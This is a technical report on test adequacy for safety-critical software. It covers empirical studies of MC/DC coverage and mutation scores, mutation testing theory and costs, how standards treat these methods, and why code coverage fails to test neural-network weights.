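Gay and colleagues made a controlled comparison on seven systems, but with automatically generated tests. The systems were four pieces of avionics software from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of the infusion pump. They made 250 copies of each system, planted one small fault in each copy, and removed the copies they could prove equivalent to the original.

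They then created test sets in two ways. In one, a model checker searched for inputs that satisfied the criterion. In the other, they generated 1,000 random tests and kept only those that added coverage. They compared each set with purely random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median percentage of planted faults caught when the oracle checked only the system's outputs. Each cell lists the figure for the coverage-based set first, then the figure for the random one.

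| System | Generated for MC/DC / random | Random tests kept for MC/DC / random | Generated for observable MC/DC / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 / 93.4 | 89.7 / 87.7 | 95.3 / 90.1 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 / 78.2 | 81.9 / 76.6 | 97.5 / 77.4 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 / 36.0 | 34.7 / 34.3 | 90.5 / 83.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 / 86.0 | 90.9 / 88.1 | 95.7 / 88.9 |
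| Shuttle docking | 23.3 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 26.9 / 2.0 |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6 / 11.3 | 6.9 / 7.3 | 43.3 / 12.1 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 / 14.6 | 15.0 / 14.6 | 58.3 / 15.4 |

On all four avionics systems, tests generated for MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests of equal length, despite achieving 95% to 100% coverage. The model checker that generated them tended to produce short tests that changed a few inputs and left the others at zero or false. Such a test can execute a faulty expression without its effect reaching an output. On part 1 of the cockpit display, tests generated this way caught 88.6% of the faults when the oracle checked every internal variable, but 18.6% when it checked only the outputs.

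The other three systems gave the opposite result because much of their code runs only after a specific sequence of events, which random tests rarely produce. On the docking model, random tests covered less than half of what MC/DC requires. A tool that searched for the missing cases therefore had a large advantage there, though it still found fewer than a quarter of the faults.

Using coverage to choose among random tests had smaller but more consistent effects. It slightly improved the detection of planted faults in the avionics systems and made almost no difference where random tests could not reach the code.

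Observable MC/DC did better than random testing on every system in the table, but it is harder to satisfy. The model checker reached only 51% observable MC/DC coverage on the docking model and 56% on the infusion pump manager. Gay and colleagues think the effort it requires is still too uncertain for it to replace MC/DC.

When tested on the pump manager's real faults, only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of random tests. The generated tests had done better than random tests on faults planted in the same system. Gay and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to omissions in the real software. The failure percentages are only a rough measure of fault detection, because several real faults were present at once and a single fault that is easy to trigger can make most of the tests fail.

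### Coverage and the number of tests

Larger test sets usually have higher coverage and also find more faults, so a correlation between coverage and fault detection could come from the number of tests alone. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of the number of tests in five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 test sets at random from the developers' tests, with 1,000 sets at each of several fixed sizes between 3 and 3,000 tests. They counted how many planted faults each set caught.

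The study measured the relationship between coverage and fault detection with Kendall's τ, which compares test sets two at a time. A value of 0.8 means that the set with higher coverage also catches more faults in 90% of the pairs, and a value of 0 means that it does so in half. When test set size was ignored, τ ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Among sets of equal size, it dropped to between 0.46 and 0.85 for one program and almost to zero for another. The relationship was weaker still when the study counted only faults in code that the tests had executed. This count measures how well a set tests the code it reaches.

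Statement coverage, decision coverage and a stricter condition-based measure all gave similar results. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore suggest that the MC/DC requirement in aviation may add expense without adding quality. Their data aren't enough to support this conclusion. The stricter measure was modified condition coverage, which differs from MC/DC in requiring every combination of conditions. The developers' complete test sets covered between 27% and 91% of statements, so the experiment didn't test the step to the 100% that the standards require. Some earlier studies they review found that coverage began to matter only at very high levels.

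Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that it is a mistake to hold test set size fixed when measuring whether coverage improves fault detection. Developers write tests when they notice an untested feature, not to reach a set number, and the new tests increase coverage, size and fault detection together. If coverage improves fault detection partly by prompting developers to write more tests, comparing sets of equal size removes that part of the benefit. The number of tests is also arbitrary, since a developer can combine ten tests into one without changing what they check.

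They add a statistical objection to studies that examine one real fault at a time. A test set either finds the fault or doesn't, and a yes-or-no result limits how high the usual Pearson correlation can go. If a proportion p of the test sets find the fault, and coverage follows a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The limit is about 0.8 when half of the sets find the fault and 0.58 when a tenth or nine tenths do. For one fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect it. A random tenth of those tests would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, so even a perfect measure would have a correlation of no more than 0.56. This limit doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who ranked test sets by the share of many planted faults that they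 caught. The objection about how developers write tests does apply to them.

Chen and colleagues instead imitated a developer who uses coverage to choose tests. They took 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in open-source Java projects, along with the developers' tests. They went through the tests in random order and kept each one that increased coverage. At every size, the chosen tests were more likely to find the fault than the same number picked at random. But if they stopped once coverage was complete, the reduced set often missed faults that the full set could find.

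Tests written by language models give a different result again. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the 2014 analysis with 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had a faulty version and a corrected one. When the models were given the corrected code, some coverage measures helped predict which model's tests would catch a bug introduced later, even with size held fixed. When the models were given the faulty code and had to expose its fault, coverage no longer reliably predicted which tests would succeed. The researchers found little sign in either case that the number of tests explained the correlations.

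The difference fits the finding by Hamidi and colleagues that models tend to write assertions that match the code they are given. A test that records a faulty result as the expected one raises coverage without detecting the fault, and it will fail if someone fixes the code.

Studies of bugs that users report after release also disagree. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and such bugs across 100 open-source Java projects. Mockus and colleagues examined two projects in more detail and found fewer defects where coverage was higher, after adjusting for factors such as how often each file had changed. Comparisons between projects are hard to interpret because developers may test complicated code more thoroughly and still leave more bugs in it. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage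 on Bug Introduction* (Schulte, Fraser and Herbold, 2026) describes a plan to separate these influences in 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects but contains no results yet.

### Coverage as a check and coverage as a target

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from not distinguishing between using coverage to check tests written from the requirements and choosing tests because they raise coverage.

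The satellite study gives the most direct evidence on coverage as a check, because its engineers followed the sequence that DO-178C prescribes. They found the paddle error and the unnecessary functions by asking why something remained uncovered, rather than by running extra tests. An experiment that only counts the faults caught by a finished test set would miss this part of the benefit. Gay and colleagues' selection from random tests offers weaker support, since random tests are a poor substitute for tests written from requirements.

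The evidence against using coverage as a target comes mainly from the tests that Gay and colleagues generated for MC/DC. Their avionics results are a reason not to accept full MC/DC from a test generator as proof of thorough testing. Such tools may still be worth using, because their tests found far more planted faults than random testing did in the docking and pump software. The tests that language models wrote from faulty code are a further reason for caution, because they can have wrong expected results as well as poorly chosen inputs.

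Inozemtseva and Holmes address a separate use of coverage percentages, which is to rank test sets. A manager might do this when comparing two ordinary software projects, but it matters less for the most critical aircraft software, where developers must bring every finished test set to full coverage or explain the gaps.

None of these studies tested the aviation practice directly. In a direct test, two teams would start with the same requirements-based tests and get the same number of extra hours. One team would spend that time investigating gaps in MC/DC, while the other would write more tests from the requirements without seeing the coverage figures.

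## How is a mutation score computed, and what does it measure?

Gay and colleagues, like Inozemtseva and Holmes, compared test sets by planting small faults in programs and counting how many the tests caught. Developers can use the same count, called the mutation score, to judge the adequacy of their own tests. It is based on a list of faults to catch instead of a list of code to run. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a 1971 student paper.

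### From small changes to a score

The tester first chooses mutation operators, which are rules for making small changes, such as replacing "and" with "or". A tool applies the rules throughout the program. Each change produces a separate faulty copy, called a mutant. The tests must pass on the original program before the tool runs them on the mutants. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original's. The tester sets aside equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input, and calculates

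mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) followed these steps for 11 programs written in Structured Text, a language for industrial controllers. They used seven kinds of mutation operator and made ten mutants per program, replacing any that failed to compile. Two reviewers checked the suspected equivalent mutants and a random fifth of the others. The researchers dropped two of the 110 mutants because their effects could never reach an output. Constants and comparisons accounted for 70% of the changes because these programs contain many of both. A score on this set therefore mostly shows how well the tests check values and boundaries.

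For example, suppose an aircraft should warn the pilot if its altitude, in whole feet, is below 500 and its landing gear is up. The table shows whether the warning is on or off in each test, with differences from the original program in bold.

| Version | 400, up | 600, up | 400, down | 500, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | on | off | off | off |
| "Below or equal to 500" | on | off | off | **on** |
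| "Below 501" | on | off | off | **on** |
| "Or" instead of "and" | on | **on** | **on** | **on** |
| Gear check removed | on | off | **on** | off |
| Altitude check removed | on | **on** | off | **on** |

The first three tests satisfy MC/DC. The first two differ only in altitude, the first and third differ only in gear position, and the outcome changes in both pairs. These tests kill three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. The two surviving mutants differ from the original only at exactly 500 feet, so adding a test at (500, up) raises the score to 100%.

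"Below or equal to 500" and "below 501" mean the same thing for whole numbers. Without one of these duplicate mutants, the same three tests would have scored 75%. Another possible mutant, "below or equal to 499", is equivalent to the original. If the tester mistakenly counted it, the three tests would score 50%, and even the four tests could score at most 83%.

The score also depends on the choice of operators. The tests (400, down) and (500, up) kill all five mutants on their own, but the warning stays off in both, so a program that never warned anyone would pass them. A mutant that replaced the whole decision with "false" would reveal this gap. *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of five operators, usually considered the minimum standard, that includes this replacement. It reports that mutation testing probably subsumes most structural criteria,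 but the example shows that this depends on which mutants are used.

To kill a mutant, a test must execute the changed code, and the error must reach a visible result. If the tool counts a kill only when one of the test's own assertions fails, the test must also check that result, so the score measures the oracle as well as the inputs.

### Competent programmers and coupled faults

A developer wants to find real faults, which may look nothing like the planted ones. Two assumptions connect planted faults to real ones. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is correct or close to correct. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed the other assumption, the coupling effect, in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. It holds that tests that reveal simple errors often also reveal much more complex ones.

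Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) explain the reasoning as a process of elimination in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The first assumption is that either the program or some nearby program is correct. Under this assumption, if the program passes the tests and the tests rule out every nearby alternative that behaves differently, the program must be correct. The coupling effect lets the tester check only a small sample of those alternatives, the ones that differ from the program by a single change.

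The evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is thin. Papadakis and colleagues cite a study in which fixing a typical real defect meant changing three or four tokens (the words and symbols of the code). Such programs are close to correct, but most differ from the correct version by more than a single-change mutant does. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) describes the evidence as inconclusive. The hypothesis also concerns people who write code, so mutants of a trained neural network need a separate justification.

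Coupling has more support. In Offutt's experiments on three small programs, tests that killed the single-change mutants also killed over 99% of the mutants with two or three changes. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, explain why one fault should seldom hide another. Suppose a program passes its data through a function g and then a function h, and a test reveals a fault in g because h receives a wrong value. A second fault, in h, hides the first only if it happens to turn that wrong value into the correct output. If h has n possible outputs and its faulty version is equally likely to be any function with the same input and output types, then

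P(the test still reveals a fault) = 1 − 1/n.

The probability is 99.9% with 1,000 possible outputs but only 50% with a true-or-false output, so this argument is weakest for the logical decisions that MC/DC was meant for. Jia and Harman cite a separate proof by Kapoor for faults in Boolean logic. Real faults also aren't random functions, since a mistake in a sorting routine rarely makes it shuffle its input instead.

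Gopinath and colleagues therefore checked the prediction on 25 open-source Apache projects. They undid past code changes one at a time, kept the reversals that made tests fail, and combined them in pairs. More than 99% of the tests that detected the separate faults also detected the combination. This shows that faults rarely hide each other. Mutation testing also assumes that tests which kill mutants will find unrelated real faults, which this result does not show.

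The theory also assumes that the two faults act in separate steps. If a programmer tries to swap x and y but writes both on the wrong side, the two mistakes form a single new fault that leaves the values unswapped. Gopinath and colleagues treat such a fault as a simple fault that the tests have to find separately.

Budd and colleagues give a counterexample to coupling that uses two programs, each written as a table of rules. The first program acts when conditions 1 and 3 agree, and the second acts when conditions 2 and 4 agree. Each mutant of the first makes one of its rules depend on a condition it previously ignored. Eight tests kill all these mutants, but the two programs give the same results on those tests and different results on the other eight of the 16 possible inputs. A programmer who connected the logic to the wrong pair of sensors could therefore get a perfect mutation score for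 a program that is wrong on half of its possible inputs. Budd and colleagues also proved that coupling holds for such tables if every rule leads to a different set of actions.

They also had a skilled tester, who knew about 25 errors in 11 programs, try to write tests that killed the mutants without exposing the errors. The tester failed for 20 of the errors, while branch coverage would have guaranteed finding only eight. One of the five errors that the tests could miss was a condition missing from a decision. As with the forgotten override in the speed limiter, the missing condition had no code to mutate.

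Mälardalen University's *EXACT Experimental Analysis of the Coupling Effect Hypothesis in Software Testing* points out that most later studies of coupling also used small programs and artificial faults. Code written by language models may be another exception. Hamidi and colleagues conclude that mutants do not couple with the faults in such code, but they had excluded the 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs that were easiest to expose, so their conclusion applies only to the harder faults. Whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults in safety-critical software is a separate empirical question.

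### Equivalent mutants

Budd and Angluin proved that no algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant. Suppose a program runs another program, Q, and then prints 1, while its mutant runs Q and then prints 2. If Q never finishes, neither version reaches its final print statement, so the mutant is equivalent; otherwise, their outputs differ. A tool that could always recognize equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

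The same limit applies to generating tests. If a tool could always produce a test set that killed every non-equivalent mutant, running a mutant on that set would show whether the mutant was equivalent.

Tools can still recognize many equivalent mutants. Jia and Harman describe one that found about 48% of those in 11 programs by searching for contradictions in the conditions needed to kill them. People have to judge the rest. Studies have estimated that 10% to 40% of all mutants are equivalent. *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants* (Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues, 2016) cites two studies in which a person needed nearly 15 minutes on average to decide that a mutant was equivalent. The paper's own seven test programs averaged only 365 lines of code and 809 equivalent mutants. At 15 minutes per mutant, judging them all would take about 200 hours per program, although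 some are obvious at a glance.

A mutant that survives every available test is not necessarily equivalent. Kabir and colleagues' formal definition counts such mutants as equivalent, although in practice they screened mutants by reading the code. Taken literally, the definition would remove every survivor from the count and give every test set a score of 100%. Kurtz and colleagues also treated survivors as equivalent, but they used 512 tests per program and had checked in earlier work that these tests missed few killable mutants.

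### Redundant and subsuming mutants

A mutant is redundant if the tests that kill other mutants will always kill it too. Duplicates are the simplest case. More generally, mutant A subsumes mutant B if some test kills A and every test that kills A also kills B. In the altitude example, only an input of exactly 500 feet with the gear up kills the "below or equal to 500" mutant, and this input also kills the "or" mutant and the one without the altitude check. Any test that kills the mutant without the gear check also kills the "or" mutant.

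Killing "below or equal to 500" and the mutant without the gear check is therefore enough. Kurtz and colleagues call the mutants in such a minimal set dominator mutants. The three MC/DC tests kill one of the two, so their dominator score is 50%, compared with a mutation score of 60%, or 75% without the duplicate.

Real sets of mutants contain far more redundancy. The programs Kurtz and colleagues studied averaged 4,850 mutants, of which only about 41 were needed as dominators. Almost any test kills many of the others, so the ordinary score rises quickly and is then a poor measure of how much work remains. Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt (2014), in *Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants*, likewise warn that redundant mutants can inflate the score. Finding the dominators requires knowing which tests kill which mutants, and therefore having a thorough test set already, so a tester can't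 simply report the dominator score instead.

Redundant mutants, however, add little to the tester's workload. Kurtz and colleagues simulated a tester who picks a surviving mutant, writes a test for it, and removes all the other mutants that the test kills. Adding 50 redundant mutants for every dominator increased the work by only 20%. Equivalent mutants add more work, because the tester has to examine each one and gets no new test from it.

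### Cutting the cost

Running 512 tests on 4,850 mutants takes up to 2.5 million executions for a program of a few hundred lines. To reduce this, tools can stop testing a mutant once one test kills it. They can also use weak mutation, which compares the mutant's state with the original program's immediately after the changed code runs, instead of comparing their final outputs. This saves time but drops the requirement that the error reach the output, which was much of the reason for using mutants.

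The simplest way to reduce the number of mutants is to choose them at random. A random sample of 1,000 mutants estimates the score to within about three percentage points 95% of the time, however large the program is. But tests written to kill only a sample can miss faults. Papadakis and colleagues report an experiment in which using a random 10% of the mutants lost about 26% of the faults, while using 60% lost about 6%.

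Testers can also use only some of the mutation operators. Offutt and colleagues found that tests written for the mutants of five operators achieved 99.5% of the full mutation score. When Kurtz and colleagues repeated the comparison on their seven programs, the ordinary scores stayed above 90%, but the dominator scores were between 63% and 79%. They then tried nearly 490,000 combinations of up to four operators and found none that did well on every program. The programs were small, but a selection that fails on small programs is unlikely to work in general.

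### Scores as targets and survivors as prompts

Because the score depends on the mutation operators, a target such as 90% means little unless it also specifies them. *Less is more*, from the developers of the Java mutation tool PIT (Pitest), advises against tracking a codebase's score and notes that enabling more operators can raise it.

As with coverage, a target can also lead people to write tests only to raise the number. Suppose the requirement for the altitude warning were "500 feet or below". The original program would then be wrong, and the surviving mutant, "below or equal to 500", would be correct. A test generator could reach 100% by choosing the input (500, up) and recording the original's output of "off" as the expected result, but the faulty program would then pass that test and the correct one would fail it.

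A tester who uses the surviving mutant as a reason to check the requirement would instead write a test for the result it specifies at exactly 500 feet, and would find the fault when the original program fails that test. The mutation score does not distinguish between these two approaches.

Google's practice is closer to the second. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes a system that shows developers at most one mutant per line of code, because evaluating every mutant would take too much computation and a full list of survivors would be impractical to act on. Developers there use the mutants to guide improvements to their code and tests, rather than writing one minimal test for each mutant. They also write stronger tests in anticipation of the mutants.

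## Do mutation scores predict the detection of real faults in safety-critical software?

Most of the evidence on whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults comes from ordinary software. To study the question, researchers need a program with many known faults and a large collection of tests for it. They can rarely get both for safety-critical software, because companies seldom publish the code and careful development leaves few faults to study.

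In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied Space, a 5,905-line C program from the European Space Agency with 38 known faults found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 sets of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585 and compared the share of real faults each set found with the share of mutants it killed. They used a tenth of the mutants their tool produced and left out any that no test in the pool could kill. On average, the sets found 77% of the faults and killed 75% of the mutants.

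Andrews and colleagues also examined seven small programs with faults planted by hand. On average, the share of faults found was 22 percentage points lower than the share of mutants killed, partly because the people who built that collection had discarded any fault that 350 or more of their tests detected.

The close match on Space is between averages, so it does not show that a test set with a higher mutation score finds more faults. Suppose one set kills 74% of the mutants and finds 90% of the faults, while another kills 76% and finds 64%. The averages are again 75% and 77%, but the set with the higher score finds fewer faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) note in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that Namin and Kakarla later studied Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

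### Real faults that no mutant resembled

Just and colleagues collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if adding this test killed at least one more mutant. A developer who had worked through the surviving mutants earlier might have written a test that caught such a fault.

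By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled. Part of the effect comes from reaching new code. The added test killed new mutants in 94% of cases when it raised statement coverage (28 on average) and in 59% of cases when it did not (two on average). The 59% figure is the better guide for critical software, because once tests execute every statement, a new test cannot raise statement coverage.

No mutant was coupled to the other 95 faults. Just and colleagues examined each of them:

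| Reason | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing operators were too weak | 25 | Two arguments of the same type in the wrong order |
| The tool lacked a suitable operator | 7 | A missing call to a function that should have processed a value |
| The algorithm was wrong or too simple | 37 | A fix that rewrote the calculation |
| The program contained code it should not have had | 7 | A special case that developers later deleted |
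| Other faults that general rules cannot imitate | 19 | Checking whether u × v is zero instead of checking u and v separately |

In the last example, the product of two very small numbers can round to zero even though neither is zero. Better tools could handle the 32 faults in the first two rows, but the other 63 show a limit of the method. A small change to a wrong algorithm usually produces another wrong algorithm, and tests that tell the two apart may not reveal that both are wrong.

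Even when a mutant is coupled to a real fault, a developer may kill the mutant with a test that does not expose the fault. Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring what share of the tests that kill a mutant also find the fault. If two tests kill the mutant and only one finds the fault, the value is 0.5.

### Why the correlations disagree

In a second experiment, Just and colleagues generated 35,141 test sets with automatic tools. For 194 of the faults, they could compare sets that found the fault with sets that missed it. For 182 of these, the sets that found the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both sets reached.

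Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found a less favourable result using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in four C programs. They pooled the developers' tests with generated ones and drew test sets at random. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the sets varied in size, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when they were the same size. They concluded that test set size explained most of the association.

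The same data also show a benefit from high scores. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of test sets with the highest mutation scores against all test sets of the same size. The top 10% found the fault significantly more often for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. The average improvement was 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. Detection can therefore improve a great deal among the highest-scoring sets even when the correlation across all scores is weak.

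Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. For half of the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault, but only about 1% of all mutants showed even moderate similarity. Suppose 10 of 1,000 mutants resemble a certain fault. A test set that kills only those 10 mutants has a mutation score of 1%, while a set that kills 500 others has a score of 50% and may miss the fault.

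The method also lowers the correlations, because they cannot be high when almost every test set finds a fault or almost none does. Chen and colleagues calculate that this was the case for most faults at 11 of the 20 set sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used. For example, 42% of the available tests could detect one fault in a chart library. At the sizes that Chen and colleagues list, every sampled set found this fault, so the recorded correlation was zero.

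Another fault gave the opposite result because only one available test could detect it. The correlation was 0.57 to 0.70 at fixed sizes, but 0.39 when size varied. If size alone explained the correlation, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for this fault too.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Andrews and colleagues compared average detection rates, and Just and colleagues looked at what changes when developers add a test that exposes a fault. Papadakis and colleagues tested whether the mutation score can rank random test sets of equal size. Mutants can resemble many real faults even if the mutation score ranks such test sets poorly.

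### Adding mutants after coverage

Developers of critical software have to reach full structural coverage and seldom choose between random test sets, so the practical question is whether mutants help after that. Chen and colleagues simulated a developer choosing tests. Until coverage was complete, choosing tests to increase coverage found faults at least as often as choosing the same number to raise the mutation score. Once coverage was complete, choosing tests that killed the remaining mutants worked better than starting a second round of coverage or picking more tests at random.

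The simulation only selected from tests that people had already written, so it cannot show how much work writing such tests would take or how many surviving mutants a developer would have to examine first.

Baker and Habli applied mutation to real airborne software in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Testing for Improving the Test Quality of Safety-Critical Software* (2013). The programs used restricted forms of C and Ada, and their tests had already met the coverage requirements for certification. The mutants still exposed weaknesses that coverage analysis and peer review had missed. Some of these weaknesses came from the requirements or the code, so more testing alone would not have removed their cause.

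*Evaluation of Mutation Testing in a Nuclear Industry Case Study* (Delgado-Pérez et al., 2018), a study from the British nuclear industry, used C code whose tests already met the structural coverage that the relevant standards recommend. At first the tests appeared to kill 82% of the mutants. The researchers then used the compiler to remove mutants that produced the same machine code as the original program or another mutant, and the score rose to 92%. Killing all the remaining mutants took 18% more tests.

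Mutation testing is harder to apply to space software, whose tests often run on simulated processors and sensors and have to meet strict time limits. If a mutation tool slows the program down, a test can fail because of the delay rather than the mutation. Cornejo, Pastore and Briand adapted the technique to these conditions in *Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). They applied it to the onboard software of a small satellite already in orbit, libraries used in other small satellites, and a mathematical library certified by the European Space Agency.

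None of this measures how many real faults the improved tests would catch, and Delgado-Pérez and colleagues call for studies of software with known real faults. Papadakis and colleagues list one study that comes closer, in which Ramler and colleagues applied mutation testing to a safety-critical industrial system of 60,000 lines. Mutation testing helped to improve the tests, but the study involved only two real faults and did not account for the number of tests. For critical software, there is therefore much stronger evidence that mutants reveal weak tests than that a particular mutation score predicts fault detection.

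### Industrial controllers and code from language models

The controller programs in the STMutants dataset have no known real faults either, so researchers can use them only to measure how well tests kill mutants. Kabir and colleagues had three language models write tests for the 11 programs, which range from 38 to 211 lines. The GPT-5.2 test set and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 test set each killed 93 of the 108 mutants, or 86%.

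For Gemini 2.5, the paper reports 102 killed mutants, or 94%, but its figures for the individual programs add up to only 92 mutants. It also reports that Gemini's tests killed every mutant that changed a comparison. This cannot be right, because the tests missed nine of the ten mutants in one program, and seven of those ten changed a comparison. The paper's conclusion that Gemini did significantly better than the other two models is therefore unreliable.

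Claude's tests killed only one of the ten mutants in that program, which controls a sequence of signals, but 92 of the 98 in the other ten programs. A controller runs its program repeatedly and remembers values from earlier runs. Kabir and colleagues explain that many of the missed mutants change the output only after several runs. An overall score of 86% would not show that the tests had barely checked the component with the most complicated behaviour over time.

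When language models write both the program and the tests, mutation offers little advantage over coverage. Hamidi and colleagues state in their abstract that mutation testing marginally outperforms coverage, but in their results, test sets chosen for branch coverage triggered more faults on average. Mutation often did best on tasks that used many software libraries, while branch coverage did best on short beginner exercises.

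Hamidi and colleagues tried to reduce the number of wrong expected results by hiding the faulty code and having the model write expected results from the task description alone. In the best case, fault detection by test sets chosen for mutation score rose from 1% to 28.6%, but the average improvement was far smaller.

Mutation scores may be more useful for comparing models that write tests than for comparing test sets written by the same model. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for each model, using sets of three tests, the correlation between mutation score and the share of bugs detected was 0.70 for one version of the score and 0.35 for another. Only the first was statistically significant. The correlations were weak among test sets written by a single model.

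### Mutants as prompts for new tests

Large companies have more experience with using individual mutants to suggest tests. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* analyses almost 15 million mutants at Google. Developers who worked with mutants wrote more tests, and fewer mutants survived over time. The researchers also looked at past fixes of serious bugs and found that mutants were coupled to real faults. If the system had been in use when developers introduced such a fault, it would have reported a surviving mutant that could have led them to it. The developers would still have had to understand why the mutant survived and write the right test.

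*Mutation-Guided LLM-Based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model creates mutants that imitate a particular kind of problem, such as a privacy leak, and then writes tests to kill them. From 10,795 classes of Android code, the system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests in trials but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. A similar system could target hazards in safety-critical software, but someone would still have to check every expected result against the requirements.

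### Mutation and fault injection in standards

DO-178C has no objective for a mutation score, though a developer could propose mutation as an alternative way to meet one of its objectives. NASA's rule for safety-critical components sets no mutation score either.

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection, which is easy to confuse with mutation testing. In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault to see whether the system responds safely. For software unit tests, the standard recommends it at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. Its examples include corrupting variables or processor registers and mutating code, so the two techniques can use the same change.

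Fault injection and mutation testing have different purposes. Suppose a separate monitor cuts engine power whenever the car exceeds its permitted speed. In a fault injection test, the tester might overwrite the speed limiter's cap with 900 km/h while the program runs, and the test passes if the monitor cuts power. In mutation testing, a tool might change the wet-road cap from 110 to 111 km/h and rerun the ordinary tests. A failed test is then the desired result, because it shows that the tests can detect the wrong cap. A car could pass every fault injection test even if its ordinary tests never checked the exact cap.

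IEC 61508 comes closest to giving mutation testing a role, because it recommends error seeding at SIL 2 to 4. In error seeding, developers insert known kinds of mistakes into the program and run the tests. If the tests miss some of the mistakes, the test set is inadequate. A mutation tool can insert these mistakes, but the standard does not prescribe mutation operators or a minimum score.

The standard also suggests using the results of error seeding to estimate how many real errors remain. If tests find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, the estimate is 40 real errors in total, with 10 still to be found. This works only if planted and real errors are equally easy to find. Andrews and colleagues' results suggest that hand-planted errors may be harder to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too high. Mutants that are easier to find than real errors would make it too low,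 which is the more dangerous mistake.

A standard that required a minimum mutation score would also have to define how to calculate it. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one score as 26% when the count includes mutants in code the tests never ran, and as 41% when it excludes them. By default, the mutation tool also counts a mutant as killed if it makes a test time out.

Developers can use mutants under the current rules without any such definition. If a surviving mutant leads an engineer to write a new test from a requirement, that test counts as a requirements-based test under DO-178C.

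## Why does code coverage say little about a trained neural network?

Most of a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the program running it reads as data. Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run, so it can reach 100% while the weights remain almost untested. A network with two neurons is enough to show this.

### Full coverage from one test

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network should output the difference between their readings, x1 and x2. Two ReLU neurons without biases can do this exactly:

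h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
output = h1 + h2

If x1 is larger, h1 equals the difference and h2 is zero. If x2 is larger, it is the other way round. A program can calculate the output with a loop:

```
1  weights = [(1, -1), (-1, 1)]
2  def network(x1, x2):
3      output = 0
4      for a, b in weights:
5          total = a*x1 + b*x2
6          if total > 0:
7              output = output + total
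8      return output
```

For the input (1, 0), the first neuron's total is 1 and the second's is −1. The condition on line 6 is therefore true on the first pass through the loop and false on the second. This one test executes every statement and takes both branches. It also satisfies MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

Suppose training had produced −2 instead of −1 in the first pair of weights, so that h1 = max(0, x1 − 2·x2). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) still give the correct output of 1, and the coverage report for (1, 0) is the same as before. But (1, 0.4) gives 0.2 instead of the correct difference, 0.6. The output is wrong whenever x1 is greater than x2 and x2 is not zero, which is half of all possible pairs of readings.

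A test on a randomly chosen pair of readings has an even chance of exposing this fault, provided the tester knows the right answer. But after the first test, coverage gives the tester no reason to run another.

A single input can execute all the code of even a large network. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

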